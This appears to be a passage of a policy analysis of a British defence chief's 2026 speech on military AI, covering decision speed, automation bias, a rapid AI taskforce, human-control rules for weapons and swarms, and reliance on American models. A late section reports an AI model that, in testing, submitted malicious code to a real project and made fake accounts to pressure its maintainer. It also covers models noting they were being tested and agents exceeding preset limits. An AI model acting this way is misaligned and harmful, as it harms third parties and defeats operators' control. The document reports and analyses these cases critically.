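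A brief lead in AI is hard to use for deterrence. Knighton wants forces that can "demonstrably" deny an adversary its aims, but Russia can count ships and missiles more easily than it can judge the quality of British software. The ministry could demonstrate its AI in exercises, but this would also help Russia to copy or counter it.

### Faster decisions

Knighton discussed two uses of AI in detail. The first was what he called decision-making advantage, which means understanding a situation and acting on it faster and better than the adversary. He took the idea from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who described combat as a repeating loop. Each side observes what is happening, orients itself by working out what it means, decides what to do, and acts. A side that completes the loop faster keeps changing the situation before its opponent has understood it.

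The value of speed depends on what the enemy is doing. Suppose a missile launcher moves every 30 minutes. An army that takes an hour to fire after spotting it will always miss. If AI cuts the hour to ten minutes, the launcher is in danger. Cutting the ten minutes to five would add much less. Speed helps most when it lets an army act within a time limit set by the enemy, such as the launcher's 30 minutes, and a general instruction to go faster doesn't identify those limits.

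Boyd's theory was also about deception, not only speed. According to Knighton, Boyd studied battles in which smaller forces beat larger ones and found that the winners deceived and confused their enemies. An enemy can try to deceive AI with decoys or false signals, and if this works, a headquarters that uses AI to act faster will also make mistakes sooner.

Knighton said the modern problem is too much information, and gave the invasion of Ukraine as an example. Ukraine moved and hid its air defences in the days before the war, which was one reason Russia never gained control of the skies. He argued that if Russia had been able to use the AI tools the US has used in Iran, it might have found and destroyed those defences and changed the course of the war.

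This is possible, but AI can find only what some sensor has recorded. Russia would have needed recent images of the new positions, and aircraft or missiles ready to strike before the launchers moved again. If the problem was old images or slow orders, better analysis would not have helped much. Knighton didn't say what the problem was. The example is also odd for a speech about deterring attacks, because the AI in it helps the attacker.

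Knighton said that Anthropic's Claude had been central to American campaign planning in Iran and had allowed faster identification of targets. He gave no source for Claude's role, but Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the American and Israeli militaries have used AI to identify and select targets in the Iran war. Their report does not show that these tools made the campaign more successful.

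### Trusting the machine too much

Knighton also said that AI could remove many of the cognitive biases in human decisions. The claim has some merit, because fatigue and career concerns don't affect software. But people who work with automated advice tend to accept it without checking it properly, and to overlook problems that the machine hasn't flagged. Knighton didn't mention this tendency, which psychologists call automation bias.

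Cole and Wilkinson describe a case from Iran that may be an example. An American strike hit a school, allegedly because the targeting data was out of date. An AI algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it failed to catch the error. Old data could have misled a human analyst too, so the case doesn't prove that AI chooses targets worse than people do. If the reports are right, though, human review was not enough to prevent the strike.

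Checking proposed targets becomes harder as AI produces them faster, even if it also becomes more accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts propose ten targets a day, one of which is wrong, and reviewers can spend an hour on each. If AI then proposes 1,000 targets a day with an error rate of 2%, 20 are wrong, and the same reviewers have 36 seconds for each target. The forces could hire more reviewers or act on fewer proposals, but both would give up some of the speed.

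Models can also have harmful tendencies of their own. Computer Weekly reported research in which AI chose nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises. Simulations are a poor guide to what a commander would do with such advice, but these results are a reason to doubt that replacing human judgement with a model's would reduce bias overall.

Knighton complained that military headquarters had "ballooned in size" over 20 to 30 years. He said they are currently people enabled by technology, and he wants them to be "technology enabled by people". He would start with teams of AI agents at the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which runs British operations overseas. Smaller staffs would save money and make a less obvious target, but would leave fewer people with the time and experience to notice when a plan is wrong.

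The ministry doesn't centrally track the use of AI in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what AI tells them, according to *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026). The forces may well check operational plans more carefully, but without central records the ministry will find it hard to learn how often AI gives its staff wrong information.

### Faster research

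The second use Knighton described for AI was research and development. Defence equipment takes many years to design, test and manufacture, and he thinks AI could shorten that process and speed up routine software updates. His example was the Whittle Laboratory in Cambridge, where Professor Rob Miller is building a "self-driving" laboratory in which AI and robots will design, make and test new engine technology.

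How much this helps depends on which stages of development take the most time. Suppose a new engine takes ten years, three of them spent on research and design. If AI cut those three years by 90%, the engine would still take more than seven. The other seven years would go on approvals, safety tests and building factories, which AI would probably shorten less. Software has no factory stage, so it should benefit sooner.

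Battlefield AI also needs data from combat, and Britain is not fighting a war that would supply it. Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer as Prime Minister over the summer, signed a deal with Ukraine on 24 August that may help. Cole and Wilkinson report that it makes Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on data from the front.

### The taskforce

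Knighton used the June speech to announce the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID), which reports directly to him. He said he was determined that it would not be "just another piece of window dressing". It has four problems to work on:

- Intelligence fusion, which means using AI to combine and analyse large amounts of intelligence from different sources.
- A picture of the electromagnetic environment, so that commanders know who is transmitting, jamming or using radar, and where.
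- Automated planning, starting at the Permanent Joint Headquarters.
- Drone swarms, in which the drones coordinate with each other. If every drone needs its own pilot, an army can't fly more drones than it has pilots, and a swarm removes that limit.

Knighton conceded that the first three might not sound very difficult, but said the forces weren't doing them even though the technology existed. Swarms are harder. Janes, a defence publisher, describes a British test with eight vehicles in April 2026, under a research contract awarded two months earlier. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* describes another 2026 trial, in which British, American and Australian swarms exchanged data. Both are useful steps, but eight drones fall far short of the "mass" that Knighton wants.

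To work faster, the taskforce can recruit outside the normal process, sign contracts without several layers of approval, and take problems straight to senior decision makers. The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* describes these as exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls, and names Rowden, a British engineering company, among its first partners.

Its budget is £100 million over four years, or about 0.03% of defence spending. The DIP gives another £100 million to Project FRONTIER, which supplies software to support decisions, £80 million to AI for Army commanders and £20 million to AI for underwater surveillance. The four sums total £300 million, about 0.1% of the defence budget. That looks small for a technology that Knighton says will decide who wins, although the true figure for AI is higher because larger programmes also include it, and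 software is cheap compared with warships.

The taskforce will work in sprints of six to nine months. If Knighton is right about the pace of progress, a model chosen at the start of a sprint could be out of date by the end. The tools will therefore have to let engineers swap models without starting again.

People who sell to the ministry have mixed views. Craig Beddis, who runs the simulation company Hadean, told Coulter (2026), in *Can the UK roll out military AI at startup speed?*, that contracts can take months or years and that small companies can't survive on free trials. Andy Bloxham, an investor, called the taskforce "a credible attempt to move at the speed of software", but said it was built on a slow system. Both would gain from quicker contracts, but Bloxham's point is a good one. The taskforce's exemptions help it develop a tool, but once the tool works, the rest of the forces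 may have to buy and support it under the ordinary rules.

Those rules have improved somewhat. Since April 2026 the ministry has had a three-month route for buying software and AI, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), by the American think tank CSIS. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award.

### What the forces already use

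Knighton told the June audience that defence was not "some kind of AI desert", and gave examples from each service. The RAF's Project Recap collects data from combat aircraft in one place and searches it for anomalies, partly with models borrowed from financial technology. The Army's Project Asgard uses AI agents and language models to help soldiers make decisions faster. Soldiers in Estonia are testing and developing it. The Navy is trying out uncrewed vessels from an experimental ship, the XV *Patrick Blackett*. Intelligence analysts have cut some identification and response times from weeks to hours.

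Another project, which Knighton didn't name, is the RAF's Project BOYD, a set of demonstrators that use AI to speed up command-and-control planning. Ministers want it to produce decisions "palpably better than those of our adversaries", as West reports in the UK Defence Journal.

He acknowledged that all this remained "small scale and to some extent experimental". The ministry's own counts are consistent with this. Coaker (2025) cited more than 400 AI-related projects and programmes in *Defence*, a written answer to Parliament. Nine months later, Pollard (2026) told an MP in *Defence* that the ministry had awarded two AI contracts since July 2024. He added that many other contracts include some AI, so the gap partly reflects how contracts are labelled. It is still what one would expect if the ministry starts many experiments and buys few of the results.

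Asgard may be the first exception to the pattern. According to the trade body techUK, it will receive £370 million by 2030, nearly four times the taskforce's whole budget.

### Results since June

Knighton credited the taskforce with already speeding up the delivery of AI models that detect things underwater. The work may well predate the taskforce, since Pollard had listed an "Underwater Acoustic Foundation Model" among five shortlisted AI projects in February, four months before the taskforce's launch. Speeding up existing work is part of its job, but a fair judgement would require knowing when the models would have arrived without it.

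The taskforce has published no results since. The Ministry of Defence promises on its *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* page to measure success by "operational advantage delivered, not technology demonstrated", but the page's news section contains only the two announcements from June. This is not yet a bad sign, because a nine-month sprint that began in June would run until March 2027, and the forces may keep some results secret.

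Investment appears slow, though the evidence is ambiguous. When an MP asked how much the ministry had invested from its protected AI fund, the Ministry of Defence (2026) replied in August that £7.2 million of the £200 million for the fund and related work was "existing committed activity". This could mean that little had been committed by then, or that nearly all of the £200 million was new money.

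In November the Royal Navy also agreed a multi-million-pound deal to put AI software from Arondite, a British company, across the UK Commando Force, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK Commandos to get AI-enabled edge from British scale-up Arondite* (2026). Using the software across the force is closer to the mainstream use Knighton asked for than another trial would be.

He accepted that the taskforce would not be enough without change across the whole department. On the day of the speech he, Healey and three other leaders sent all staff a letter, the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). It encourages everyone to use AI and to take existing training courses within a year. Every major exercise is to include AI, every civil servant is to have an AI-related objective, and successful local experiments are to get a clear route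 to wider use. The leaders promised "specific, measurable lines of effort", but only the training has a deadline. Healey resigned the next day, and the department has had two more Defence Secretaries since.

The details were to follow in a new Defence Strategic Approach to AI, which Knighton said would come out later in the year. The Ministry of Defence did not appear to have published it by early December 2026. The ministry had launched its first Defence AI Strategy in 2022, also at the AI Summit in London, according to Tech Monitor. It stated in that strategy that there was "no single overall owner for AI in Defence". Knighton now has direct charge of a taskforce, but not of everything requested in the letter.

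The Ministry of Defence has also not said publicly whether AI is making the forces more effective. An MP asked in July what assessment it had made of the adoption of AI and drones. Its reply, *Armed Forces* (2026), lists programmes and their budgets but contains no assessment.

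## What limits does he set on military AI, and what do they leave open?

Knighton spent most of his London Tech Week speech on why the forces should hurry and only a few sentences on what they must not do. He said British policy was still that "humans, not machines, are accountable for decisions", above all those about lethal force, and that people must make them within the correct legal and policy framework. He also promised "context appropriate human involvement", the official phrase for deciding case by case how closely people must control a system.

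Many listeners probably took this to mean that a person will approve every strike. But the rule could mean any of these:

- A person approves each strike before it happens.
- The machine can strike by itself, but a person is watching and can stop it.
- A person answers for the outcome, whether or not anyone was watching.

### What UK policy requires

UK policy always requires someone to be accountable, but it requires approval or live supervision only in some cases. The main policy document, the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), requires human involvement in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. This can be real-time supervision or "control exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". A commander could therefore satisfy the policy by setting where, when and what a weapon may attack, then leaving it unsupervised.

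The ministry's example is a ship defending itself against hypersonic missiles, which may arrive faster than a person can react. This is about the least controversial case the ministry could have chosen, because the target is a missile with nobody on board.

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, turns the policy into instructions. For every agreed use of a system, staff must record how people are involved and who is ultimately accountable, and review this if the use changes. They must also limit the system's behaviour, for example by place, time or function. The uses with the greatest ethical risk go to one of the department's most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

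JSP 936 contains no list of banned systems. The ministry reasons that compliance depends on how a system works, not on what it does, and thinks most concepts could be made acceptable. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the forces must withdraw it until someone senior enough has reviewed it. This protects against further bad strikes but doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop one already under way.

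A year later the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on how the department was applying JSP 936, described the human as "the accountable actor". It tied the need for human intervention to each person's legal duties, from development to use. Knighton's wording in June was close to this, so he was probably restating existing policy rather than adding a stricter rule.

### A swarm and a ship

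The choice between approval, supervision and accountability matters greatly for drone swarms, one of the four problems Knighton gave his taskforce. Suppose a commander sends 40 armed drones to search a few square kilometres for 20 minutes, and their software flags 90 possible armoured vehicles. At 30 seconds each, one person would need 45 minutes to check them all.

One reviewer would need 45 minutes to approve all the strikes, so the drones would have to leave before most of the targets were checked. Three reviewers could do it in 15 minutes. Approving every strike is possible if the forces are willing to pay for enough reviewers, but it also requires a working video link to every drone, which the enemy will try to jam.

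A single supervisor who can only intervene would face a new target about every 13 seconds. The supervisor could call off the whole swarm if something was obviously wrong, but couldn't judge each target properly. *Human in the loop*, from the British AI security research laboratory LASR, argues more generally that human control may not scale to such systems because operators can't respond quickly enough.

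If the policy requires only accountability, the commander sets the area, the 20 minutes and the type of target, and answers for the result. Suppose one of the 90 vehicles is a tractor, and a drone kills the farmer. The commander would be at fault if they had chosen an area full of farms or ignored a known error rate. But if the area looked empty and the software had passed its tests, there may be nobody to blame. JSP 936 spreads responsibility among everyone who contributed, including those who prepared the data. That is fair, but it could leave each of them with only a small share.

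The farmer's protection therefore depends mostly on how tight the limits are. A swarm that may attack only tanks, on one stretch of road, for five minutes is much safer than one that may attack freely across a district. The published policy requires limits but doesn't specify how tight they must be, and neither did Knighton.

The naval trial he described in the same speech is a milder case. AI combines data from an uncrewed vessel's sensors so it can navigate and make decisions "without any human input". He mentioned no weapons, so the main danger is a collision, and accountability with preset limits may well be enough. But he called the work a foundation for a "hybrid navy" of crewed and uncrewed ships, and the government wants a prototype uncrewed missile platform by 2030. If software steers a vessel that carries missiles, it affects what those missiles can reach, even if a person still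 fires them.

### How much risk to run

Knighton accepted that the taskforce's methods carry risk and said he wanted to change the balance. The greater the opportunity, he said, "the greater the risks we should be prepared to run".

This is sound advice for choosing between experiments, but it works less well when the people who bear the risk are not the ones who benefit. If an AI planning tool fails in a trial, the headquarters loses some staff time, whereas a failed swarm may kill civilians who had nothing to gain from its use.

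JSP 936 is stricter than his principle. The level of approval a project needs depends on how likely and how serious the remaining harm is, so a large military benefit doesn't by itself lower the level required. Staff must halt development or use if a project poses a catastrophic risk they can't yet manage. Knighton said "clear policy assurance" had helped the taskforce deliver, which suggests the taskforce still has to pass these checks despite its exemptions from other rules.

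The checks are unfinished, however. When the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, it called the document an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools didn't exist yet. In 2025 the ministry described its responsible-AI work as "at a formative stage" and named the shortage of qualified people as the biggest problem. If the forces start many more AI projects without hiring more people to check them, they will have to accept either delays or less thorough checks.

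### The promised safeguards

Knighton announced one new safeguard in the speech, an advisory group of technical, ethical and operational experts. Jade Leung, then the Prime Minister's AI adviser, was supporting its creation.

The group may already exist. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) reports that the ministry has replaced its AI Ethics Advisory Panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group. Drone Wars UK campaigns against armed drones, and the ministry does not appear to have confirmed the change or named any members. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says that Leung stepped back from her post at the end of September for personal reasons and that a successor will follow "in due course".

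If the ethics panel no longer exists, its loss matters, but only to a limited extent. The panel included outside critics and had met ten times by October 2025, but it could only advise. As of 2022, it had played no part in policy on lethal autonomous weapons, the subject on which outsiders most wanted a say. The new group could be an improvement if it covers weapons and the ministry publishes its advice.

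The other safeguard is the Ministry of Defence's promise, in the June letter to staff, to work with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models. Together they would "explore" ways of rapidly evaluating any model from any supplier for any task. AISI has existed since 2023, but there is no public sign yet of the new testing capability. That capability would be useful because the forces intend to change models often, and each new model could fail in new ways.

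### "Swayed by the AI doomsters"

Knighton's most direct comment on the dangers of AI itself was that he was "perhaps swayed by the AI doomsters". He gave this as part of the reason he half hopes progress will slow.

"Doomsters" usually means people who fear that advanced AI will escape human control. Knighton didn't say whether he shares that fear, and put "the debate about predictions to one side". He then discussed two other dangers, that Britain might adopt AI too slowly and that its adversaries would use it without scruples. His view of adversaries has some support. Cole and Wilkinson report that in July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in Ukraine.

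Knighton didn't discuss AI systems that act against their operators' intentions, which became a practical problem over the summer. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament as AI minister that agents had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended" in incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI.

In July, AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately it often said that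 such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

This matters for British policy because control through preset limits works only if the machine keeps to them. The concern is greater for the AI agents Knighton wants in the Permanent Joint Headquarters than for a simple drone, since general-purpose agents have more ways around a restriction. An agent that has to produce a plan by a deadline might, for example, use data it was told not to use. A named officer would still be accountable, but might not find out until later. Knighton couldn't have known about AISI's incident in June, but the ministry can take account of it in its promised new approach to AI.

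### Who controls the best models

Knighton argued that because adversaries will use AI unethically, "we must control access to the most capable models developed in the West". This would help if Russia and China can't build or steal models that are nearly as good. It also assumes that Britain will have access, which isn't up to Britain. The leading models he named are American, and Google DeepMind, whose London base he mentioned, is American-owned.

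The letter to staff reflects this. In it, the Ministry of Defence promised to work with the US government to help Britain get access to American frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available. Two days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). The two probably included Claude Fable 5, whose exam score Knighton had just quoted as evidence of rapid progress.

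It isn't clear whether any British defence users lost access. But a headquarters that relied on one of these models could have lost it for 19 days without Britain having any say.

Cole and Wilkinson describe "kill switch" anxieties in Westminster, or fears that Washington could turn off technology Britain depends on. They expect the dependence to continue, and in September the two governments agreed a new partnership on AI and autonomy. Tinline (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *UK’s armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch* that Britain can develop advanced technology without giving up its autonomy or the alliance. That is probably easier for specialised tools, such as software that interprets sonar, than for frontier models.

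The ministry's promise to avoid being locked in to one supplier would help, although any substitute for the best model will be worse. The forces could also run models on their own computers where suppliers allow it, and practise working without the models.

### The critics and the government's reply

The main parliamentary challenge to UK policy came from a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems. According to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*, the committee's demands included meaningful human control at every stage of a weapon's life, a working definition of an autonomous weapon, and a ban on AI in nuclear command and control. In a Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2024), one speaker said human control over deployment was essential for "both human moral agency and legal compliance".

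The government replied that it was already committed to using AI safely and responsibly, and would always obey national and international law. Its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* added that it was working with allies on standards for military AI and on holding those who misuse it to account. The ministry had argued in 2022 that countries would struggle to agree on a definition and that advances in technology might make it outdated.

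The lack of a clear definition weakens one of the government's firmest promises. The ministry says Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to the committee, Professor Enemark pointed out that the UK defined autonomy so strictly that the term seemed to cover only some highly sophisticated future AI. JSP 936 has since loosened the definition, from a system that understands "higher-level intent" to one that can act on high-level goals. But the promise covers only weapons without context-appropriate human involvement, and setting a weapon's limits in advance counts as involvement. The swarm in the example above could therefore choose its own targets without the government breaking its promise.

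Drone Wars UK quotes a *Financial Times* headline from the summer about the military looking at "allowing lethal strikes without human approval". Allowing such strikes would apply the 2022 policy rather than reverse it, though it would alarm many people.

Other critics doubt that accountability works in practice. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. This is a serious objection to a policy based on accountability, because nobody can be held accountable for harm that the ministry hasn't recorded.

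The American strike on the Iranian school is also a warning. Drone Wars UK says it killed at least 157 people, mostly children, and cites a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said some staff had expected the targeting software to flag out-of-date information. More than six months after the strike, the Pentagon had not published its own findings. Britain might do better, and it could show this in advance by committing to investigate such strikes and publish the results by a deadline.

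Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use AI. Drone Wars UK goes further and wants the government to resist the rush to AI weapons altogether. In October, an MP asked how Britain was helping to regulate military AI internationally. The reply, in Anderson and Kumaran's *Armed Conflict* (2026), mentioned a UN resolution, talks on responsible use and work with NATO, but no binding treaty.

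### The missing assessment of deterrence

In the June letter, the ministry also promised to assess how AI "reshapes deterrence risks and opportunities". It does not appear to have published an assessment by early December 2026, but it promised only to produce one, so a classified version may exist. Wes Streeting, whom Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) names as the latest Defence Secretary, would presumably now decide whether to publish it.

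The assessment would need to cover a risk that Knighton hasn't addressed. If Russia sent a few drones towards a NATO position in Estonia to test the alliance's reaction, soldiers might hold fire while their commanders worked out what was happening. An autonomous defence with preset limits could shoot at once and, if those limits allowed, might follow the drones back to the people who launched them. A fast response may deter Russia from trying, but if it tries anyway, commanders will have less time to prevent a war that neither side wanted.
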